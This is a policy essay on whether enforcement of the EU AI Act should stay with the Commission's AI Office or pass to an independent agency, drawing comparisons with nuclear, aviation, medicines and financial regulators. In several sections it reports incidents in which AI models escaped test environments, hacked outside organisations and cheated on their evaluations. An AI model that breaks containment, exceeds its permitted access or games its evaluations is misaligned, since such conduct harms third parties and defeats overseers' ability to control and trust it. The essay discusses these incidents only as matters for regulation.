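# Independent regulators in the United States and the European Union as models for a European AI agency

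## The AI Office, the regulators it is compared with, and the question

The AI Office is the department of the European Commission that enforces the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which other companies build into their own products. These rules are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI and sorts them by risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with little or no risk, as the Commission's *AI Act* overview explains.

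The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no legal independence. The Commission is led by politicians, and it proposes EU laws, runs industrial policy and negotiates trade agreements. Critics of this arrangement want an independent regulator, a public body that applies the law to companies and whose decisions elected politicians cannot direct. They cite the regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft, medicines and finance as models. The question here is whether those bodies suit AI and which of their features a European agency could copy.

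### The AI Office and the models it oversees

The AI Office has little legal existence apart from the Commission. The definition that accompanies the European Union's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024) describes the Office as a "function" of the Commission and says that any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. So when the Office opens an investigation or fines a company, the Commission is legally responsible for the action. By contrast, EU legislation creates an EU agency as a body separate from the Commission, with its own legal personality, staff and management.

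*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) lists three outside bodies that advise the Office at EU level: the European AI Board, where the member states sit; an Advisory Forum; and a Scientific Panel of independent experts. None of them can give the Office orders. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

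The Act has two tiers of obligations for models. Under the first, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The second tier covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, whose providers must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples of these risks include cyberattacks, models that escape human control, large-scale manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and contributions to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and accidents. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. The second tier is the nearest legal equivalent of frontier AI, the most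 capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the debate about an independent agency is mostly about this tier.

### What the Office can do since 2 August 2026

Providers have had to obey the rules on models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026.

The Office can now demand documents and information from a provider. Under the European Union's text, it can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the Board, if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Office may commission independent evaluations, which can include access to source code. If an evaluation finds a serious problem, the Office can require the provider to reduce the risk, or request that it restrict,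 withdraw or recall the model.

A provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

None of these powers amounts to pre-release licensing, under which nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has approved it. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess the risks. It may then release the model without permission.

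The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's first tool of choice, and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office still took its first formal step quickly, sending requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative".

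In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on their evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the episode in the week before the enforcement powers took effect. Asked about such incidents in September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

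Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model still being tested in its laboratory falls outside the rules. A new agency would face the same uncertainty because it would apply the same definition.

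### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation mostly simplifies and postpones other parts of the Act, but it also expands the Office's responsibilities for AI systems. An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, built around a model, which is the trained network.

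The Office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including when the model and the system come from two firms in the same group. It is also solely responsible for AI that is part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities keep responsibility for several sensitive areas, even where the model and the system share a provider. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions.

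The Office has gained the powers of a competition authority over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can order a company to explain how a system works and to preserve data, and it can make a company's promises legally binding. If a company resists, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Act's chapter on models contains neither a right of entry nor a daily penalty, so the Office can investigate a chatbot more forcefully than the model inside it.

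The Office has one new task that is a little like licensing. When a high-risk system that falls under the Office needs an outside assessment before it goes on sale, the Office is now responsible for that assessment. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, the specialist organisations that already test many products for the EU market.

The member states also let the Office choose whether to open an investigation. An early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, would have required it to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that a later draft made this optional, and the final law says that the Office "may" start an investigation. This leaves room for political influence, because a regulator that is free to decline a case can face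 pressure to do so.

The amendment did not change the Office's independence. It requires that the Office have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office's funding still depends on the Commission's allocation and the EU's annual budget negotiations.

It also left the Office's powers over models unchanged. It did not amend Articles 88 to 94, which contain those powers, or Article 101, which contains the fines for model providers. A smaller change does affect these providers. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice for models through an implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy.

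### The reviews due in 2028 and 2029

The Act leaves open whether to create an agency. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers and whether it needs an upgrade and more resources. By 2 August 2029, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole, including "the possible need for a Union agency" to fix shortcomings in enforcement. It must assess enforcement and report again by 2 August 2031, attaching a proposal for an agency if it finds reason to.

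The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates. None of its clauses amends Article 112, and one of its recitals cites the article as still in force.

In the reviews, the Commission will be judging its own department, and recommending an agency would mean giving up power. The review dates are deadlines, so the Commission could propose an agency sooner. The same article requires it to propose amendments whenever developments in technology make them necessary.

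### The six regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up an older commission that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NRC is run by five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. They serve staggered five-year terms, and under the statute the President can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

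The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control in the United States. It has been part of the Department of Transportation since 1967, so advocates of an AI agency are mistaken when they list it beside the NRC as an independent regulator, as they often do. For some years before 1967 it stood outside any department, but even then it had a single administrator and was not an independent commission. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes until Congress abolished it, was an independent commission. The FAA's safety record therefore cannot show that a safety regulator needs independence from the government of the day. If anything, it supports the case for leaving AI with the European Commission.

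The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in Cologne, handles aircraft certification for the EU, as the FAA does for the United States. It approves aircraft designs in its own name, and a manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service in the EU without that approval. The Commission adopts the binding safety rules, usually based on EASA's drafts, and national authorities still supervise most airlines.

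The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in Amsterdam, assesses new medicines through committees of scientists from the member states. It then gives an opinion, and the Commission takes the legal decision on whether to authorise the medicine. The Commission nearly always follows the opinion, so the agency's influence is much greater than its formal power.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) was set up in 2011 and is based in Paris. It directly supervises a few kinds of financial firm, including credit rating agencies, and can fine them. It coordinates the national supervisors for the rest of the securities markets.

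The newest of the six is the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which began work in Frankfurt in 2025. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders, while national authorities supervise the others. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, about six and a half years before direct supervision is due to begin. If the Commission proposed an AI agency at the 2029 deadline and the process took as long, the agency would begin supervising around 2036.

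### Mandate, removal protection and capture

A regulator's mandate is the set of goals, subjects and powers that the law gives it. For example, a town's food inspector has the goal of keeping diners from falling ill. Her subjects are restaurants and canteens, and she has the power to visit kitchens and close the dirty ones. She has no power over prices. If the town also told her to attract more restaurants to the high street, she would have a dual mandate, which is a duty both to promote an industry and to police its safety. If she then found mice in the town's most popular restaurant, she would have to choose between the two duties.

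Removal protection means that a regulator's head or members can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as serious misconduct. A football referee has similar protection. The league can drop him for taking a bribe, but the home club cannot have him replaced at half-time for awarding the visitors a penalty.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery. A driving examiner in a small town with one driving school might have coffee with the instructors, hear their side of every complaint and hope for a job there when he retires. After some years, he might pass pupils he would once have failed. Removal protection would not prevent this, because the pressure on him does not come from anyone who could dismiss him.

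### Four views and five points of dispute

There are four main views on who should regulate frontier AI in Europe. Some would leave enforcement with the Commission, which already has the powers and has begun to use them. Others would move that work to an independent EU agency. A third group wants a safety regulator, closer to the NRC or EASA, that would require developers to show a model is safe and get a license before releasing it. A fourth group opposes any single powerful AI regulator, arguing that it would do more harm than good or that the work belongs with several bodies.

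One disagreement is over how much power the EU may legally give an agency under the Meroni doctrine, the EU court's rule that agencies may receive only clearly defined powers that courts can review. Another is over how broad the agency's mandate should be, and in particular whether a body that polices AI should also promote it. People also disagree about whether protection from dismissal makes regulators better at their job. In the United States, that protection is at issue in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*. Regulatory capture is a further concern, especially where a handful of companies employ most of the experts.

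The last point is the knowledge gap, which includes both what developers know about their models that a regulator cannot find out and what nobody can yet measure. Buscemi and colleagues, one of whom works at the AI Office, write that AI assessment has many metrics "without settled thresholds". There is often no agreed passing score for properties such as robustness or bias, whereas an aircraft certifier can test a wing against a required load. If AI has no equivalent figure, even a more independent regulator would have to rely on expert judgment, and much of that expertise is in the companies it regulates.

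## The case for leaving enforcement with the European Commission

*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, concludes that enforcement of the AI Act should stay with the Commission for now, despite doubting the Commission's fitness to enforce digital law. It describes the Commission as a political body that might spare American companies to avoid tariffs, or punish them to help European rivals. It recommends that an independent agency take over enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

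Five months earlier, Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) made a broader call and counted the AI Act among the laws that had strengthened the Commission as a digital enforcer. The exception for AI seems to have come from examining each law separately.

### Three laws and one candidate for an agency

Bruegel holds that a new agency must improve enforcement and be legally and practically feasible. It applies these two conditions to the three digital laws that give the Commission a large enforcement role.

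The Digital Markets Act restricts how the companies behind the largest app stores, search engines and social networks may use their market power. It grew out of the Commission's competition cases. If an agency enforced the Act, the Commission would still enforce competition law, because only a treaty change could take that power away. The two bodies could then pursue one company for the same conduct and perhaps punish it twice, which EU law forbids. Bruegel sees no strong case for having an agency enforce the Act.

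The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to remove illegal content and reduce the risks their services create. It attracts the most political pressure of the three laws, because opponents in both the United States and Europe call it censorship. In January 2026, Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it. Bruegel also expects the act's obligations to stay much as they are, so the Commission could give up the staff who enforce it without much harm to future legislation. An agency would therefore bring more benefit and fewer drawbacks for this law than for the other two.

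The legal obstacle is smaller for the AI Act than for the Digital Markets Act, because checking a product against set requirements leaves little room for the political choices that the Meroni doctrine keeps from agencies. A footnote acknowledges that the duty to reduce systemic risks may require more discretion, and this duty matters most for frontier AI. But Bruegel's *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), a newsletter from the same week, mentions legal hurdles for both laws. Bruegel's main objection to moving enforcement of the AI Act, however, concerns timing.

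### Changing rules and scarce experts

The argument starts from the Act's short history. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament rushed them in after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the rules that the AI Office now enforces against the largest developers were an afterthought. Then, in November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, about nine months before it could enforce these rules.

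AI Office staff also help prepare the Commission's proposals for AI legislation, and Bruegel expects the proposals to get significantly worse without them. The Office produces the codes of practice and guidelines that shape how the law works (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Suppose an official discovers that companies can satisfy a reporting duty with two vague pages. If she works for the Commission, she can tell the colleague drafting the next amendment, or draft it herself.

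A separate agency would probably take expert staff away from the Commission. The European Chemicals Agency, for example, began with experts who moved from the Commission to Finland. The AI Office has few people to divide. Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The agency might suffer too. Bruegel warns that an agency cut off from drafting laws can lose its influence on them, and a change in the law may affect a market more than any single case.

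Bruegel concludes that this loss currently outweighs the benefit of independence. It expects the rules to become more stable and says an agency may then become desirable.

Events since March 2026 mostly support its description of the rules. The final Omnibus postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). In April, the AI Office was still assessing the new risks from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Some members of the European Parliament now want to add rules on liability, according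 to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### The Commission's record and the cost of a move

Bruegel found no evidence in March 2026 that the Commission had wrongly enforced any of the three laws. We can learn very little from this about enforcement of the AI Act, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules on models. Bruegel also admitted that wrongful inaction is hard to prove, since outsiders rarely know enough to say that the Commission should have opened a case.

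The record under the other two laws is more informative. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and it took 19 enforcement actions under the Digital Services Act between May and the autumn, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025). In December it found that X, Elon Musk's social network, had broken the Digital Services Act. It acted while the US government was demanding weaker digital rules in exchange for lower steel tariffs. A political body can evidently act against large American companies, though the record cannot show how many more cases an independent regulator would have brought.

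Bruegel estimates that setting up an agency would also take three to four years, using AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority, as its benchmark. AMLA was legally created in June 2024 and should be fully operational about four years later, not counting the negotiations over its law. While the new agency was being set up, the AI Office would have to keep supervising companies as its staff prepared to move to another city.

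Having one enforcer for several laws also has a practical advantage. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images linked to Grok, its AI tool. It has since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the same law, so OpenAI's product now falls under two sets of rules. Uuk summarises a proposal by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. That should be easier while both teams belong to the Commission. This is a difficulty for Bruegel's plan, which would move the platform team to an agency and leave the AI team at the Commission.

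### What the Commission says

The Commission has defended its position mainly by defending the Act. In September 2026, a journalist asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, and a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission also told Soares that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. On that reading, the Act covers models that are still in the laboratory, though some lawyers dispute this.

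Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, rejects the complaint that the rules are out of date. She told Reuters in an interview that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). The Commission also says that introducing the Act in stages lets it learn from applying the first rules before the later ones start. This is close to Bruegel's argument that whoever manages the law learns from its enforcement.

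Otherwise, these statements support strong rules more than the choice of the Commission as enforcer. An independent agency could apply the same lifecycle duties and consult the same experts. If lawmakers foresaw what was coming, as Virkkunen says, the rules should need less rewriting, so there is less reason to keep their enforcers close to the drafters.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

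The Office prepared its procedures first. A Commission regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how to evaluate models and run proceedings that may end in fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler reports that the Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

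In late August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, including Chinese developers. The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

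The Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the Office judged insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. On 23 November the Office briefed the panel on its "first enforcement actions".

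By early December the Commission had announced no fine, no compulsory evaluation and no restriction or recall of a model. It had been active in its first four months of enforcement, but had only asked questions. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, wrote that requests for information "are not enough to enforce the AI Act" on their own. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same German party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

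According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act requires on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. Its response to the missing report will be an early sign of how it treats a clear breach by a large American company, and a better one than the questionnaires.

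### Replies to the argument

Bruegel would have an agency wait until the rules are stable, but it doesn't say how to judge whether they are. Lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models in a hurry, and they are now considering rules on AI agents and liability. If AI continues to develop at this speed, the rules may never be stable enough to hand over enforcement, and the Commission would keep the task by default.

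The rules on models have also changed less than the argument implies, since the Omnibus mostly dealt with other parts of the Act. An agency that took over only these rules would receive one of the more stable parts. It is still unclear how the rules apply to AI agents and unreleased models, but the Office could answer much of this through guidance and individual cases. By August 2028 it will have had two years to do so.

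The loss of expertise is a more serious objection, which an agency could only partly address. EASA's experts help to draft aviation rules from outside the Commission, and an AI agency could do the same for technical rules. It would have less influence over amendments to the Act itself, which the Commission would still propose. But Bruegel cites research by Koop and Hanretty suggesting that agencies are more likely than governments to employ people with the necessary technical skills, so an agency that took 40 experts from the Commission might end up with 200.

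Making Virkkunen responsible for both simplifying the digital rules and enforcing them also has a drawback. An official who hopes to persuade companies that the rules are becoming lighter has a reason to postpone a large fine. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) describes a Commission "caught between policing the rulebook and courting the governments" whose companies it supervises. Zenner advises Voss, so doubts about the Commission as an enforcer extend into von der Leyen's political camp.

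Some complaints about the AI Office would also apply to an agency. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a restriction can say it has shut the model down and is using another. An agency with the same powers would get the same answer. Better funding does not require a new body either. AMLA charges fees to the 40 financial groups it is to supervise and expects to have slightly more than 400 staff, far more per company than the AI Office has. The Commission already charges fees to very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, and legislators could let it charge AI developers too. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the Commission to give the Office more resources, expertise and "political backing". The request for political backing counts against leaving enforcement with the Commission, since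 an independent regulator would not need it.

### What evidence would move each side

The reviewers in August 2028 may have few decisions to judge. The Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act just under two years after the rules began to apply, and its first decision under the Digital Services Act took a little over two years. At that pace, the first decisions on AI models would come in the second half of 2028.

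People who favour leaving enforcement with the Commission should change their minds if it shelves a well-founded case during trade talks, or if the missing OpenAI report has no consequences and nobody explains why. They should also reconsider if the chapter on models has not been substantially amended by 2028, because the main reason for waiting would be gone.

The case for an agency would be weaker if the Commission fined or restricted a leading American AI model despite threats of retaliation, and the EU's courts upheld the decision. A revision of the rules for AI models that relied heavily on what the AI Office had learned from its cases would also weaken it. Such a revision would be the first direct evidence for Bruegel's claim about expertise, which so far rests on a reasonable expectation about how the Commission drafts its laws.

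## The case for an independent EU enforcement agency

Supporters of an agency want to separate the people who enforce digital law from those who negotiate with foreign governments. According to CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Bangemann report on the information society recommended a European digital regulator as early as 1994, and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, proposed one again in his 2024 report on the single market.

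### Earlier proposals

In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff. It would have been independent but accountable to the Parliament and the Council, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*. The Office would have been much weaker than the agencies in later proposals. It would mainly have advised and coordinated national authorities. If those authorities disagreed about who should handle a case, the Office would have had three months to issue a binding decision.

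The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The case for an EU AI Agency* shows that smaller technology firms wanted an agency, but some conservative members of the Parliament had objected to the cost. The final Act kept the name "AI Office" but did not make the Office independent. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) put it inside the Commission's own digital department.

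Two proposals followed in late 2025. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis (2025) argues that a stronger agency would make policy more coherent, improve risk assessment and help the EU cooperate with other countries. He adds that it would serve the EU's aim of technological sovereignty. That aim fits poorly with the argument for a neutral enforcer, because an agency meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology has a reason to treat foreign companies more harshly.

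The other proposal came from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. De Streel and Meyers (2025), in *EU regulation and institutions for digital competitiveness*, suggest a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's digital laws. National regulators would continue to oversee smaller firms. The structure comes from banking supervision, where the European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks together with national authorities. CERRE's 2026 version of the proposal explicitly includes the AI Act.

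The proposal comes from people with some connection to the industry, since several of CERRE's members are companies that such an agency would supervise. Amazon, Apple, Booking, Microsoft and Qualcomm all gave the 2025 project support or input, as did the Irish and Greek telecoms regulators. CERRE is funded by membership fees and project sponsorship, and members may suggest research topics and comment on drafts, according to its *Shaping policy and regulation for competitive and green democracies* (2026). The authors have the final say, and the companies may not like the result.

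### Turning HaDEA into an enforcement agency

*Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes starting in 2027 with a forum where the EU's digital regulators share information, then creating a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 EU budget period. In the long run, it calls for changing the EU treaties to give such agencies a firmer legal basis.

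The proposal is to build the agency out of HaDEA, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes in Brussels. HaDEA already has offices, accountants and a personnel department. Its responsibilities have changed with successive EU budgets, and no group of member states has a strong interest in keeping them as they are. Other executive agencies would take over its programmes.

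Zenner and Koomen's blueprint for converting HaDEA would legally create a new agency, even though they promise that it requires "no new EU agency" and no standalone legislative proposal. HaDEA is an executive agency, which may only manage EU programmes and cannot fine companies. The EU would therefore need a founding law to turn it into a different kind of body, and would have to amend the AI Act and four other laws to transfer the powers. HaDEA's staff run grants, so most of the investigators would come from elsewhere. The conversion would save some administrative work and might help politically, because governments that dislike new EU bodies could treat it as a reorganisation.

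The agency would investigate, inspect, audit and fine companies under the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. It would also handle some cross-border data cases where national enforcement had failed. An executive board of a chair and five other full-time members would decide on infringements and fines. The Commission would propose candidates for the chair, and the Council would appoint one with the Parliament's approval. A Commission representative would attend board meetings without a vote. Board members would be protected against removal, and fees from the supervised companies would cover part of the budget.

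Each stage of a case would have a legal deadline, modelled on the 12 to 15 months that recent EU rules allow for cross-border data protection cases. If the agency missed a deadline and did not catch up, a board of appeal could set a binding date. These measures would not shorten the court proceedings that follow a decision, which took more than seven years in the Google Shopping case, so Zenner and Koomen also want a special digital chamber at the EU's General Court.

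The Commission would keep the power of designation, deciding which platforms count as very large and which AI models fall into the systemic-risk tier. These decisions involve more political judgment than investigations do, so leaving them with the Commission makes the plan legally safer under the Meroni doctrine. CERRE doubts that political decisions can be separated so cleanly from enforcement, which also involves policy choices, such as which cases come first. It wants politicians to be able to state their priorities openly, without any say over individual cases.

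### How many people the agency would need

The staffing plan starts from the ratio at AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority, which expects to have about ten employees for each financial group it supervises directly. Zenner and Koomen apply this ratio separately to four areas of work, so they count a company once for each area it falls under.

| Area of work | Companies | Staff |
|---|---|---|
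| Market power of the largest platforms | 7 | 70 |
| Online safety | 17–18 | 180 |
| General-purpose AI models and data | 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity | 7–8 | 80 |

The total is 470 people, reported as a range of 450 to 500. The agency would supervise only 20 to 24 different companies, so it would have about 20 people for each on average. At least five companies would fall under all four areas and have 40 people each.

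The AMLA comparison supports a smaller number because, as Bruegel notes, only half of AMLA's staff will do direct supervision. If the agency needed only direct supervisors, five per company in each area would give about 235. AI models may well need closer attention than banks, but that would need separate evidence.

The plan would still greatly increase the number of staff working on AI. The team for AI models and data would have 140 people, as many as the whole AI Office had shortly before its enforcement powers began. About 350 of the agency's staff would come from the Commission's enforcement units, and the agency would recruit another 100 to 150 from national authorities, civil society and industry. The figure of 350 is based on the Commission's planned posts, not on its current staff. Zenner and Koomen cite a 76% staffing shortfall in the Commission's supervision of the Digital Markets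 Act. If the Commission does not fill its posts, the agency will have to recruit far more people.

Bruegel fears this transfer of experts would damage the drafting of AI law. Zenner and Koomen would keep policy and designation officials at the Commission and have the agency publish yearly assessments of new technological risks for lawmakers. They also think Bruegel's objection about unstable rules will no longer apply by 2028, when the Commission will have enforced the rules on models for two years. They question how much the Commission gains from having all the teams in one institution, since the AI Office and the platform teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes.

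Timing may be the harder problem. The EU negotiates its long-term budget every seven years, and Koomen told Bertuzzi in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that missing this round would mean waiting for the next. But the talks are already entering their decisive phase, and the Commission and many national governments have opposed a central agency in the past.

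### Evidence that the Commission yields to pressure

The Commission has repeatedly changed its plans after foreign threats. In 2012, according to Bruegel, it backed down from charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from other continents. In 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital levy after American pressure. In 2024 it dropped rules meant to shield cloud services from foreign legal interference after the US threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts.

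In all three cases the Commission gave way on the content of the rules. An enforcement agency would have had no say in those decisions, so the cases are weak evidence for creating one. Cases against individual companies are more relevant, but the evidence on them comes mostly from press reports.

Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed its 2025 decisions against Apple and Meta after US tariff threats. Also in 2025, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because he feared it would endanger a trade truce with the US. In early 2026, von der Leyen reportedly held back a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than thirty civil society groups protested.

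Yet Euronews, which published Bertuzzi's article, has also reported an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs". The reports are therefore better evidence that politics delays decisions than that it prevents them. Delay still matters for AI, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time regulators reach a decision on it.

In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, Küsters tried to measure the effect by using a database of official documents on the Digital Markets Act to compare the months before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. After the inauguration, the Commission seemed to communicate more but make fewer formal enforcement decisions. The total number of documents rose 18%, from 3.44 to 4.05 a month, while formal enforcement decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month.

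These rates are based on only about 14 formal decisions in each period, the first lasting 10.5 months and the second 16.5. If the Commission's underlying pace had not changed, chance would produce a drop this large about one time in six. The first period also began just as the law's main obligations took effect, when the Commission opened five investigations at once, so some slowdown was likely afterward. Küsters says the pattern is consistent with political pressure but does not prove it, and he mentions staff shortages as another possible cause.

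Pressure can also push the Commission to be too strict. Bruegel found that the Commission's official documents on digital policy used the words "protect European" an average of four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This is a crude measure, but an American company fined by an institution that uses this language has some reason to suspect protectionism. The Commission may also be too lenient with European companies. Zenner and Koomen argue that it has a reason to spare national champions when it needs their governments' votes, and they expect Mistral, the French AI developer, to be among the companies the agency would supervise.

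None of this evidence concerns the rules on AI models. Küsters argues that the AI Office has the same weakness because it too is part of the Commission. That is a good reason to expect similar pressure on the Office, but it is not evidence that the Office has yielded.

### A model of trade threats

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why independence might help. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. Bruegel writes the gains and losses as letters, so the numbers here are invented to fit its assumptions. If the EU enforces its rules, it gains 3 and the US loses 2. In a trade war, the EU loses 5 and the US loses 4, on top of any gain or loss from enforcement.

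| | US imposes tariffs | US does not impose tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces, because enforcing leaves it 3 better off whatever the US does. The US does not impose tariffs, because they would leave it 4 worse off whatever the EU does. The EU ends up with 3 and the US with −2.

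Now suppose the US announces that it will impose tariffs if the EU enforces, and the EU believes it. The EU would get −2 from enforcing and 0 from giving way, so the Commission gives way. The US gets 0 instead of −2 and never has to impose the tariffs.

The threat works because the EU would lose more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement. If it lost only 2, it would still be 1 better off by enforcing and could ignore the threat. The Commission is therefore most vulnerable when the case is modest and the threatened tariff is large.

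Finally, suppose an independent agency decides the case and no politician can stop it. The EU will then enforce the law regardless of US threats. The US ends up with −6 if it imposes tariffs and −2 if it holds back, so carrying out the threat leaves it 4 worse off without stopping enforcement. Bruegel compares this to an army that has burned its only bridge back and so cannot be frightened into retreating.

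### Where the model may fail

The US might impose the tariffs anyway, and the EU would then get −2, which is worse than the 0 it would have had by giving way. If the probability of retaliation is p, an agency gives the EU an average of 3 − 5p. With these numbers, the EU should prefer an agency to a Commission that always yields if it thinks p is below 60%, because the average is then above zero.

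A government may accept a loss now so that others fear it later. Bruegel gives the example of the Trump administration's 2025 tariffs on cars from Canada and Mexico, which raised prices in the US and damaged American manufacturers. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the President needs Congress's authorisation for such tariffs, but he can still use a 1974 trade law to retaliate against foreign measures that he considers discriminatory.

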